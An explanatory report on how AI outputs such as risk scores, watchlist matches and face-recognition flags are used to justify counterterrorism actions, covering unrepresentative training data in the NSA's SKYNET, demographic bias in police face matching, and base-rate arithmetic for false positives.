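# Transparency, human oversight and representative data in AI systems used to justify counterterrorism actions

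## What does it mean for an AI output to justify a counterterrorism action?

Counterterrorism is how states prevent, stop and punish terrorist violence. It is mostly preventive, so officials often act against people on a prediction, before any attack. Police and intelligence services have traditionally started from a known suspect or a partly uncovered plot. McKendrick (2019) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that machine learning has also made it plausible to analyse the routine activity of a whole population to find people whom nobody had suspected. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that searched Pakistani phone records for terrorist couriers, is an early example.

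Governments now use AI for purposes including surveillance, biometric identification, border management and military targeting, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a note for a meeting in Geneva. Vestner (2026), in *Human Rights related to AI in Counterterrorism*, groups the uses outside armed conflict under detecting, predicting and responding to terrorism. In each of these uses, an official receives an output from the system, such as a risk score, a watchlist match or a proposed target. Here, an output justifies an action when the state relies on it as a reason for acting. This definition leaves open whether the reason is good enough, which is hard to check.

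### From data to action

Suppose a border agency wants to pick out the few people who deserve a closer look from everyone who books a flight into the country. McKendrick notes that algorithms routinely assess the risk of air passengers. The agency starts by collecting names, payments, routes, phone numbers and earlier trips. To learn from this data, the software needs past cases with answers. A *label* is the answer ("terrorist" or "not terrorist") that someone has attached to a case in the data used to train or test a system. The *ground truth* is the fact that the label should record.

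A person can be on a watchlist without being a threat. In November 2004 an FBI agent mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the US no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014) describes the error in detail. At trial the government conceded that she was no threat to national security. An AI system that took its labels from the list a month after the error would have had Ibrahim in its training data as an example of a terrorist.

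The software works out from the labelled cases which features tend to go with the label "terrorist". It then gives each new passenger a *score*, a number for how closely the passenger's record resembles the cases with that label. A score can look like a probability without being one. In August 2024 police wrongly arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a town some 300 miles from his home, after face recognition software returned a "93 percent match" (Biometric Update, *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, 2025). Scores of this type measure how similar two images are on the software's own scale, so the 93 did not mean there was only a 7 percent chance that Dillon was the wrong man.

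The agency can't question everybody, so it picks a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a case. A *flag* is a system's output that a person, place or message is suspect, usually because a score passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more real threats but also more innocent people. A passenger who scores 91 out of 100 is flagged if the threshold is 90 but not if it is 92. The choice depends on how many officers are on shift and how the agency weighs a missed attacker against an innocent traveller's missed flight, and the data don't determine it.

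An officer then sees the flag and decides whether to let the passenger go, ask questions, refuse boarding, or send the name to another agency. The software is a *decision-support system*, meaning that it recommends or ranks options while a human formally decides.

### What can follow a flag

The possible actions range from deleting a post to killing someone. A lethal strike is the most extreme because no later finding can reverse it. In 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli military was using AI, including a system named Lavender, to select tens of thousands of targets in Gaza. The US military reportedly relied on AI to map bombing sites in Caracas during the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Both governments present these as counterterrorism operations, according to *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, a Just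 Security article by staff of the campaign groups Privacy International and Statewatch.

In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a surveillance system that flags people for investigation. Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), an English version of a leaked official bulletin, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" to officials in four southern prefectures between June 19 and 25, 2017. After "verification", officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials put a further 2,096 under preventive surveillance. The Chinese government denies that any documents or orders for detention camps exist and describes the centres as vocational schools whose trainees can go home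 regularly. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published that denial, reports that linguists and other experts verified the leaked papers.

Watchlisting puts a person's name in a database that other officials consult. In the most severe cases, it stops that person from flying. An agency can delete the entry, but it then has to find every copy.

The loss of a visa can last for years, even though the person can usually apply for another. The US government rejected two later applications from Ibrahim, according to The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box, a Woman Was Barred*. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) first reported "Catch and Revoke", an AI-assisted review of student visa holders' social media accounts for signs of sympathy with terrorism, which the State Department began in March 2025. A department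 spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that people who support foreign terrorist organisations threaten national security. Three labour unions believe the programme punishes opinions. The Intercept (2025) reported that they sued that October, saying it had suppressed their members' speech. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists the case as in litigation.

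Removing online content is the easiest of these actions to undo. A platform can restore a post in seconds, but the event the post was about may be over by the time the platform does so.

### Lead, corroboration or main ground

"The government used AI" can describe very different decisions. One way to tell them apart is to set aside the AI output and examine what else in the file supports the action.

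If the output was only a *lead*, investigators used it just to decide where to look, so the case for acting should be as strong without it. McKendrick records that before the 2017 suicide bombing in Manchester, an experimental algorithm had flagged the future bomber as worth closer investigation. Acting on that flag would have meant opening a file and gathering evidence.

An output serves as *corroboration* when it adds weight to evidence that exists independently of it. That independence is easily lost. For example, police have taken a face match straight to a witness and placed the matched photograph among pictures of people who look less like the culprit, and witnesses then tend to choose the matched face. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes the wrongful arrests of at least seven people to such line-ups. Each case appeared to have two pieces of evidence, a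 match and an eyewitness identification, but the identification was largely a result of the match.

When the output is the *main ground* for an action, the other evidence is not enough to support it. A 2025 Washington Post investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, examined how American police use face recognition. Among the 23 agencies with sufficiently detailed records, nearly two-thirds had arrested people on AI matches without independent evidence. These were ordinary criminal cases, and another 17 agencies gave too little detail to judge, so the share is not a precise estimate for policing in general, let alone counterterrorism. It does show that officers treat a match as sufficient often enough to be a concern. In Xinjiang the practice was written policy. Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) instructs officials to put terrorism suspects into "concentrated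 training" if they cannot for the moment rule out the suspicion. Under that rule, a flag needs no supporting evidence and stands until somebody disproves it.

### How a lead turns into a ground

An output's role can change without anyone deciding that it should, especially when the output passes between agencies. The two best-documented examples predate modern AI, and humans made the mistakes in both.

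Ibrahim's case began at San Francisco airport on January 2, 2005, when police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials soon realized that she did not belong on the no-fly list and removed her from it. The next day, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found, a State Department visa official wrote in an email that a stack of pending visa revocations contained "virtually no derogatory information". Ibrahim's was among them. The official saw no practical way to learn why the FBI was investigating these people except by phoning each case agent, and had no time for that. The office would therefore treat the opening of an investigation as itself a sign of possible ineligibility. It revoked Ibrahim's visa on January 31. A week later, a colleague guessed in another email that she would probably qualify for a new one.

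An investigation is meant to find out whether a suspicion is true, but in this case the fact that an investigation was open was treated as its result. The database behind the no-fly list also supplied data to lists at other US departments and in Canada and Australia. The Nation quotes the judge comparing information in the database to "a bad credit report that will never go away".

In October 2001 Canadian police saw Maher Arar, a resident of Ottawa, talking in the rain with the target of a terrorism investigation. They made him a "person of interest", someone to find out more about. When they asked US customs to look out for him, they described him and his wife as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. In *Analysis and Recommendations*, the Arar Commission, a Canadian public inquiry, found no basis for that description. The police also handed over the investigation's entire database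 without the written limits on its use that their own policy required. In September 2002 American authorities detained Arar in New York and then sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. The commission thought it very likely that the Americans had relied on Canadian information, but it could not tell what part the lookout request had played because US officials declined to testify. IRPP's *Arar* reports that Canada later compensated him.

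An AI flag, if anything, loses its context more easily than a detective's hunch. It may start out with a score, a threshold and a warning to use it for investigation only. After one export, it can be just a tick in a column headed "suspected terrorist", and the recipient has no detective to ask about it. Context can also be lost within a single case. The Daily Record (2026) reported on a woman, Williams, who was jailed because of a faulty face-match tip. The police department pointed out that an independent judicial officer reviews all charges for probable cause. Criminal justice experts replied that officers sometimes seek a warrant without revealing that the identification came from software, which leaves the reviewer unable to take that into account.

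### Sound is different from correct

An action is *sound* if the supporting evidence available at the time, correctly weighed, met the standard that law or policy required. It is *correct* if the person was what the state took them to be.

Whether an arrest is justified depends on the grounds police have when they make it. Suppose they arrest a man because a reliable informant has named him and his bank account shows payments for detonators. Weeks later they learn that he is innocent: his brother had been using the account, and the informant had confused the two. The arrest was still sound. Now suppose police arrest a woman because a system gave her a high score, which nobody could explain or tried to check, and they find a bomb in her flat. Although she is guilty, the arrest was baseless, because officers who arrest on such scores will also arrest innocent people.

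A single case can include both justified and unjustified steps. The Arar Commission found it reasonable to watch Arar and to request a border lookout for him, even though he was innocent, but it condemned the label attached to him in that request. US watchlist officials make a similar distinction in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. They say an agency can correctly list someone based on the information it has, then remove the name when new information arrives. A removal therefore doesn't prove that the original listing was unsound.

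The amount of evidence needed for a sound justification depends on the action. In the US system that GAO describes, a citizen can lose access to faster airport screening merely for being associated with a suspected terrorist. Extra searches at the airport require reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism. A flight ban also requires a specific kind of threat, such as a threat to an aircraft. The same AI flag could therefore be enough to justify a few questions at a gate but far too weak to justify a ban.

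The standard for justifying an action does not always rise with the harm, however. US law lets the secretary of state revoke a visa at any time, at the secretary's discretion, and the official who handled Ibrahim's file considered "law enforcement interest" sufficient. The revocation arguably met that low standard, just as every detention that followed the Xinjiang instruction arguably met the instruction's own standard. Critics of such actions may mean that officials fell short of the standard or that the standard itself was indefensible, and evidence for one complaint may not support the other.

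### What a checker would need to know

Several people and institutions may have to judge whether an action was sound, some before it and some long after. One is an *oversight body*, an institution outside the operating unit with legal power to inspect, question or stop a secret programme.

| Who checks | What they need to know | What often stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who receives the flag | What set it off, and how often such flags are wrong for people like this one | Nobody has measured the errors; the software gives no usable reason |
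| Official who authorises the action | What evidence remains without the flag, and whether anyone tested it | The file arrives without its caveats; the operator simply agreed with the machine |
| Oversight body | Thresholds, error rates and reviewers' decisions across all cases | Agencies keep poor records; the supplier guards its methods |
| Court | What officials knew at the time, and whether an AI output was part of it | Secrecy claims; applications that leave the software out |
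| Affected person | That a flag exists, and what it alleges | The state will neither confirm nor deny it |

Poor data, opacity and weak review cause these gaps. If the labels are wrong, or the cases in the data do not resemble the people whom the system screens, nobody can say how reliable a flag is. In the Asser Institute's *Interview UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*, Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, raised both unrepresentative data and false positives, and argued that people need explainable systems in order to complain and seek a remedy. He wants to end *opacity*, a person's inability to learn how a system produced an output because of technical complexity, official secrecy or commercial confidentiality. Weak review is harder to notice, because a human's signature suggests a judgement that may never have taken place.

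Opacity depends at least partly on who is asking. In Ibrahim's lawsuit, the judge read the classified documents in private, but Ibrahim never saw them. But even the classified file can't contain an error rate that nobody has measured, or the reasons of an official who approved a flag without weighing it.

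## Whom do the data represent, and whom do they leave out?

To measure how often its flags are wrong, an agency needs cases whose answers it already knows, and those cases have to resemble the ones it will meet in practice. *Representative data* resemble, in the respects that affect the output, the people and conditions to which the agency will apply the system. A mismatch in shoe size, for example, does no harm if no part of the score depends on it. The same data can therefore be representative for one use and not for another. Photographs from London police stations may be fine for testing a search for London suspects but poor for testing cameras at a checkpoint in northern Iraq.

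The software derives its scoring rule from the *training data*. Testers then measure the rule's errors on *test data*, which should contain only cases not used in training. The *input data* are the records the agency holds on the person it is scoring. Each can fail separately. Skewed training data produce a poor rule, and if the test data have the same skew, the tests won't reveal the problem. If the input data are wrong, for example because a man's file contains his cousin's phone records, even an excellent rule can give him the wrong score.

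### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

SKYNET, the NSA's search for terrorist couriers in Pakistani phone records, is one of the few counterterrorism systems whose training and test data outsiders can examine. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a top-secret slide presentation leaked by Edward Snowden, describes the system. The agency knew of a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find other phones whose users "behave similarly". It used metadata, which record when and where people use their phones and whom they call, but not what they say. For each phone it computed 80 features, such as how many mobile phone cells the phone had passed through and how many calls it received per day. The agency planned to score about 55 million phone identities, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

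The analysts had data on seven known couriers, or more exactly seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card identity. They drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random to represent innocent people. They removed one courier, trained the software to tell the other six from the random phones, and checked how high the software scored the one left out. They repeated this for each of the seven. Then they chose the threshold that caught half of the couriers and counted how many random phones scored above it. That count gives the *false positive rate*, the share of innocent people whom the system flags.

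The analysts' first method measured how much each phone differed from the average courier's. Its error rates in early experiments looked tolerable, at 10 to 20 percent, but those experiments compared the couriers with phones that were too easy to tell apart from theirs. The method did "much worse" once the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, which were the phones they meant to search.

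A better method, the random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. It lowered the false positive rate to 0.18 percent but missed half the couriers. When the analysts added more training cases, the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

| Method | False positive rate at a 50% miss rate | Same rate applied to 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 that the NSA was already monitoring |
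|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 (expected) |
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, extra training cases | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The 99,000 in the third column is 55,000,000 × 0.0018. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, make the same calculation and conclude that the NSA may have wrongly labelled up to 99,000 Pakistanis as terrorists. They point out that a rate of 0.008 percent would be exceptionally good in a spam filter. But the 99,000 are phones, and some people own two while others share one. The figure is also hypothetical. It is what would result from applying the tested threshold to the whole country, and there is no evidence that the NSA ever flagged everyone above that threshold. The analysts looked at the top 100 and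 top 500 scores.

### Too few confirmed cases

Catching half of seven couriers means catching three or four, so the threshold depends on the score of the middle-ranked courier, and one courier with different habits could move it a lot. A system's *sensitivity*, the share of real threats it flags, is just as uncertain. If a system catches four out of seven, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 18 to 90 percent. Even that range assumes the seven were drawn at random from all couriers.

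A second measure in the same slides shows how fragile the results are. For each removed courier, the analysts divided one by the courier's position in the ranking. They then averaged the seven results, so a higher number is better. The extra training cases made this average slightly worse, from 1/9.9 to 1/14, but cut the false positive rate by a factor of more than twenty. With so few couriers, whether the extra data appears to help depends on which of these two reasonable measures is used.

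Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, became the best-known critic of the method. He told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes a harsher, more widely circulated remark that if the NSA tested the model on the records it had used for training, its assessment was worthless. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* went further, reporting that the agency did not appear to have tested the system on new data.

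That is wrong for the couriers, since the analysts held each one out before scoring it. The slides don't show whether the analysts also held out the 100,000 innocent phones. If they counted false alarms among phones used in training, the 0.18 percent rate is too low, because the training data already labeled each of those phones "innocent". Ball's general complaint about the size and selection of the data applies either way.

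### Known because somebody looked

Intelligence services identify a courier by intercepting his calls, following him, or catching someone he worked with. The seven known couriers cannot include anyone who never carries a phone, and they probably don't include anyone from a network that nobody has penetrated.

In the slides, the known couriers' phones mostly group together when the analysts sort all phones by similarity. Couriers everywhere may live alike, or the NSA may have found a few people from one organisation who used the same routes and precautions. In the second case, leaving one courier out of the training data and finding him from the data on his six colleagues is much easier than finding a courier unconnected to them. Holding couriers out of the training does not solve this problem, because the held-out courier comes from the same small group.

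The extra training cases that produced the 0.008 percent figure have a related weakness, because their labels reflected earlier analysts' suspicions as much as the ground truth. The analysts searched the agency's reports for the word "courier", collected the phone identities in them, and kept the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. A phone in a report about couriers might belong to a courier, his brother, or someone the report's author wrongly suspected. The travel filter then selected phones for the kind of behaviour that the forest was supposed to learn from the data. Some of the new cases were presumably real couriers, and the improvement may be real too.

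The same thing happens in ordinary policing when officers search one neighbourhood more than another. Their records contain more offenders from the one they search more, even if both have the same rate of offending, and later actions based on those records can widen the gap.

### Innocent by assumption

The analysts openly stated their other assumption, that the random Pakistani phones were "nontargets", though nobody had investigated the 100,000 owners. This is a sensible approximation because couriers are rare. If couriers owned 550 of the 55 million phones, a random draw of 100,000 would contain one on average. At a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, one courier hidden among the 180 false alarms hardly matters. At 0.008 percent there are only eight false alarms, so if one of them is a real courier, the system looks noticeably worse than it is.

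The more serious problem is that the sample of 100,000 leaves out the innocent people most at risk of being flagged, those who live somewhat like couriers, such as long-distance traders, drivers, aid workers and reporters. Most people in a random sample don't travel much and are easy to tell apart from couriers. If Pakistan had 50 journalists who regularly met militants, a random draw of one phone in 550 would include none of them about nine times out of ten. The forest would then have no examples from which to learn to distinguish journalists who interview al-Qaeda members from couriers who carry their messages.

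The best-known person flagged in the slides fits this description. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. His slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and, a few lines down, as working for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member when The Intercept (2015) reached him by phone. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

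Hosni and Vulpiani point out that Zaidan was "linked" to al-Qaeda in the sense that he met its leaders, but not in the sense that matters for counterterrorism, which is working for its aims. They doubt that any classifier could tell the difference from such data. The Intercept noticed that the slide also includes a terrorist watchlist number for him, so the government had apparently listed him before SKYNET scored him. An analyst who already believed the listing would have read the high score as a success. The slide gives no evidence for the listing, and the NSA declined to explain it.

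How the agency used such scores is also disputed. After press reports suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people, Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether its output had served as a basis for targeting at all, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. No public document shows that a strike rested on a SKYNET score. A second NSA presentation, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists the courier models as one tool among many and includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. According to the Just Security article, analysts most likely combined such output with other intelligence, but outsiders cannot know how much weight they gave it without more transparency. Robbins's reply is a good answer to the claim that SKYNET chose people to kill, but it does not answer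 Ball's criticism, because a score that feeds into a human judgement still needs an error rate.

### When the world differs from the training data

A system trained on plenty of correctly labelled cases can also fail when the conditions it is used in differ from those in its training data. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The project started with video from the types of drone then watching ISIS, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a higher early figure of about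 80 percent for people, vehicles and buildings, a week into combat trials.

These numbers concern early software and different tasks, so they are not a sound basis for estimating what Maven can do now. They do show how much an average can hide, because a commander who knew only the 60 percent figure would have been badly misled on a snowy day. Maven has since moved from the deserts of the war on terror to the South China Sea, as The Wire China puts it, and each move raises the question of whether its data represent the new conditions. Outsiders cannot easily answer that question because, according to Lawfare, the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

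Language can also differ between training and use. Spoken Arabic varies so much between Morocco, Iraq and Gaza that software trained to flag terrorist content using formal Arabic, or the propaganda of one group, may misread an ordinary post in dialect. The word *shahid*, "martyr", appears in praise of suicide bombers and also in death notices for children killed in air raids. A training set with many examples of the first and few of the second would lead the software to flag death notices. A single accuracy figure for "Arabic" would not reveal this, and neither would a test on English posts. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, most machine-learning tools for extremist content also cannot identify what a writer intends, and the platforms refuse to let outside experts examine their data. Outsiders therefore cannot check how errors vary across dialects.

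### Faces that the software confuses

The numbers for face recognition are more reliable, because testers can recruit volunteers whose identity they know. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a government-commissioned test of the software British police use to search the Police National Database for faces from crime scenes. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer's own picture was in the database for some searches but not for 3,914 others, where any face scoring above the threshold was a false match.

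At a threshold of 0.8, false matches occurred in 0.04 percent of searches for white volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. An overall rate would have hidden nearly all of these differences. The person at risk is usually someone in the database whose old custody photograph comes up as a candidate, rather than the person in the crime-scene picture. The laboratory measured these gaps but did not trace them to the training data, so they are evidence of unequal performance, and unrepresentative training data is one possible cause.

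At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches and still put the right person first in 91.9 percent of the searches where that was possible. However, the test database was much smaller than the real one, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Finding no false matches in that many searches is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.08 percent, and the laboratory's rule of thumb is that a low false-match rate grows in proportion to the number of faces searched. With a hundred times as many faces, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 8 percent. The volunteers' pictures were also generally of good quality, which many crime-scene images are not.

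Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully argued against stricter settings and for keeping the biased system, because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. It also reports that officials had known of the bias for over a year. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told. The Home Office says it has since tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

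That phrase can mean that the groups fare equally, or that the test produced too few errors to tell. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested a different product that scans passing crowds, illustrates the problem. At a threshold of 55, three volunteers set off a false alert (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man), which is too few to compare groups. At thresholds of 50 and below, errors were more common and the differences between groups were significant. The recognition rate also varied by place and date. On one day at Piccadilly Circus, the software recognised 93 percent of the volunteers on its watchlist. On another day in Oxford Street, it recognised 84 percent, though both days were bright and sunny.

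### The wrong record

All these tests assume that the data on each person are correct. SKYNET scored phones, and a phone's travel history stays with it when its owner changes. If a courier sells his handset and SIM card to a student, the student's record will include a month of the courier's suspicious travel. Watchlist records can also be wrong about a person, and the errors can spread. Other departments received copies of a mistaken entry about Rahinah Ibrahim.

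Records also go out of date. In 2026, during the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. The most recent reporting, summarised by Just Security, indicates that commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was outdated. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, the Pentagon has not published a completed investigation, and the strike was part of a war between states rather than a counterterrorism operation. The case is still relevant because US forces were using AI to process targets at about ten times the earlier rate. AI can rank targets from outdated records as quickly as from current ones, and a model's accuracy in testing does not show whether a building in those records has since become a school.

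### Can better methods fill the gaps?

Collecting more data can fix a gap in a dataset when the new cases are of the kind that was missing, as when Maven's engineers add pictures of tanks in snow. But adding ten million more Pakistani phones to SKYNET's data would mostly add innocent people, who were already well represented.

Hosni and Vulpiani give a mathematical reason to doubt that a large volume of data is enough. The chance that a past case matches the present one on *D* independent measurements, each to within a fraction *ε* of its range, is roughly *ε^D*, so finding a match takes about 1/*ε^D* cases. With ten measurements and a tolerance of 5 percent, that is 20^10, or about ten trillion cases. SKYNET had 80 features, but the formula exaggerates the difficulty SKYNET faced, because many of the features overlapped and a random forest does not require a close match on every one. The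 formula still explains how a database of millions of people can contain nobody much like an unusual person.

*Reweighting* makes some training cases count more and others less, so that their proportions match the population. If women make up 1 percent of the training cases but 20 percent of the travellers, each woman's case counts twenty times. This corrects the proportions but adds no information. Ten women's cases counted as two hundred still describe only ten women, and an unusual case among them now has twenty times the influence. Reweighting cannot represent a group that has no cases in the data, because there is nothing to weight.

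Testing each group separately, as the National Physical Laboratory did, reveals differences in accuracy that an average hides. This requires enough known cases in every group, which is feasible with volunteers' faces but not with only seven couriers. Even if error rates were equal across groups, the number of errors could still be large. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) cites an estimate that screening air passengers in the EU with 99.9 percent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year, and notes that removing bias would not solve this problem.

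More data of the same kind, new weights and separate tests all start from cases that somebody has already observed. To learn about undiscovered couriers, an agency would have to investigate people who had aroused no suspicion. No agency could investigate enough of them, and few people would want it to. With 550 couriers among 55 million phones, it could expect to find one only by investigating 100,000 randomly chosen owners thoroughly enough to expose a trained conspirator.

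### Ranking with a skewed sample

Defenders of such systems can reply that an agency with time to read 500 files doesn't need a trustworthy error rate. It only needs the software to put better candidates near the top, and an unrepresentative sample may be good enough for that.

This is exactly right if a courier's habits made no difference to the chance of being found. Suppose investigators have already found a tenth of all couriers. Software that learns to recognise *known* couriers then gives everyone a score that is one-tenth of their true probability of being a courier. Every score is too low by the same factor, so the order is correct.

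The software's ranking can be wrong when some habits make couriers easier to find. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people who drive a certain mountain road are couriers, and investigators have found half of them. Among people who take a certain train, 4 in 1,000 are couriers, but investigators have found only a tenth of them. Known couriers then make up 1 in 1,000 drivers and 0.4 in 1,000 train passengers, so the software will rank the drivers first, although the passengers are twice as likely to be couriers.

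SKYNET's analysts had some evidence that their ranking was useful. When they ranked all 55 million phones, the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, about 33 times the 0.64 expected by chance. But monitoring only shows that the agency had taken an interest in someone. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and a person described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The comparison therefore shows that the software could pick out people who already interested the NSA, which is a weaker result than finding couriers. That may be enough to decide which files to read first, provided that the reader then looks for evidence from outside those phone records. For example, the top-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was a journalist, whose published interviews would have been such evidence.

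## How many of the people flagged are innocent, and can the error rate be known?

An officer who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is that this person is a threat. The general answer is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are real threats. Tests on known cases don't supply it. They supply the system's sensitivity (the share of real threats it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of innocent people it flags). To get from these to the positive predictive value, the agency also needs the *base rate*, the share of real threats in the population being screened:

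positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all travellers who are threats and get flagged. The denominator is the share of all travellers who get flagged, including those who are innocent. Because nearly all travellers are innocent, even a tiny false positive rate can result in many false flags.

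### Ninety right and ten thousand wrong

Suppose that 10 million people fly into a country in a year and 100 of them are real threats. The software flags 90 percent of the threats and 0.1 percent of the innocent. It therefore flags 90 threats, misses 10, and also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent travellers. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are threats, is about 0.9 percent.

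Overall accuracy, the share of travellers for whom the system gives the right answer, is close to useless when threats are this rare. A vendor could truthfully call this system 99.9 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.999 percent accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 100 threats.

Even if the software caught all 100 threats, only 1 percent of its flags would be right. Instead, cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise that share to about 8 percent. For half of the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent traveller in 111,000. Raising the threshold for a flag could achieve part of this reduction. If the software then caught only 30 threats and flagged 100 innocent people, 23 percent of its flags would be right, but it would miss 70 threats.

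The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the agency runs the same software on 10,000 people named in a captured membership file, and 100 of them are threats. It flags 90 threats and about 10 innocent people, so 90 percent of its flags are right, even though the software is no better than it was at the airport. An agency therefore can't assume that a positive predictive value from one setting applies in another.

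Nobody knows the base rate for real travellers, because the count would have to include undetected terrorists. If there were 10 threats among the 10 million instead of 100, about 0.09 percent of flags would be correct, compared with about 8 percent if there were 1,000.

### When a second test helps

Testing the flagged people again can reduce the number of innocent people flagged. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 of the 90 threats and 10 of the 10,000 innocent people, so 89 percent of those still flagged are threats.

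The improvement is this large because each flag multiplies the *odds* that the person is a threat by the test's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, rise to about 1 to 111 after one flag, and reach about 8 to 1 after two.

All of this assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that an innocent person flagged by the first is no more likely than other innocent people to be flagged by the second. The table shows what happens to the 10,000 false alarms when that assumption fails.

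| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second test repeats | Threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 100% (same data, same errors) | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

In the bottom row, two programs flag a person based on the same details in the same booking record, so the second flag adds no information. Two red marks in the file may still make an official more confident than one would.

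Evidence from separate data sources is not always independent. A journalist who interviews militants will have suspicious travel in his phone records and suspicious company on a surveillance camera. The phone company and the camera operator share no data, but his job explains both results. A match on a second country's watchlist also confirms nothing if that country copied the entry from the first. To judge whether two pieces of evidence are independent, a checker has to consider whether one innocent explanation would account for both.

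### How well can anyone know the rates?

The example treats the 0.1 percent and the 90 percent as known. In practice an agency estimates them from tests, and even if a test finds no errors, the true error rate could be well above zero.

If a system's false positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* innocent people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a test on *n* innocent people with no false alarms, statisticians put the 95 percent upper bound on the false positive rate at roughly 3/*n*. For 3,000 people, the bound is 0.1 percent. That result is compatible with a perfect system, and also with the system in the example, where 99 flags in 100 are wrong.

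To show that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, the level at which about half the flags in the example would be right, the agency needs about 300,000 verified innocent cases with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the agency would need about 474,000 cases. The cases also have to be mostly different people. If 30,000 frequent flyers make ten trips each, the agency has 300,000 records but much less evidence than it would get from 300,000 different travellers, because someone whose habits don't set off the software in March probably won't set it off in April.

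The agency can run the software on 300,000 randomly chosen travellers and investigate only those it flags, because a person it doesn't flag can't be a false alarm. At the example's base rate, though, the sample would contain about three real threats, and the software should flag most of them. If investigators wrongly cleared even one of these, they would count a correct flag as a false alarm, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would rise by more than half.

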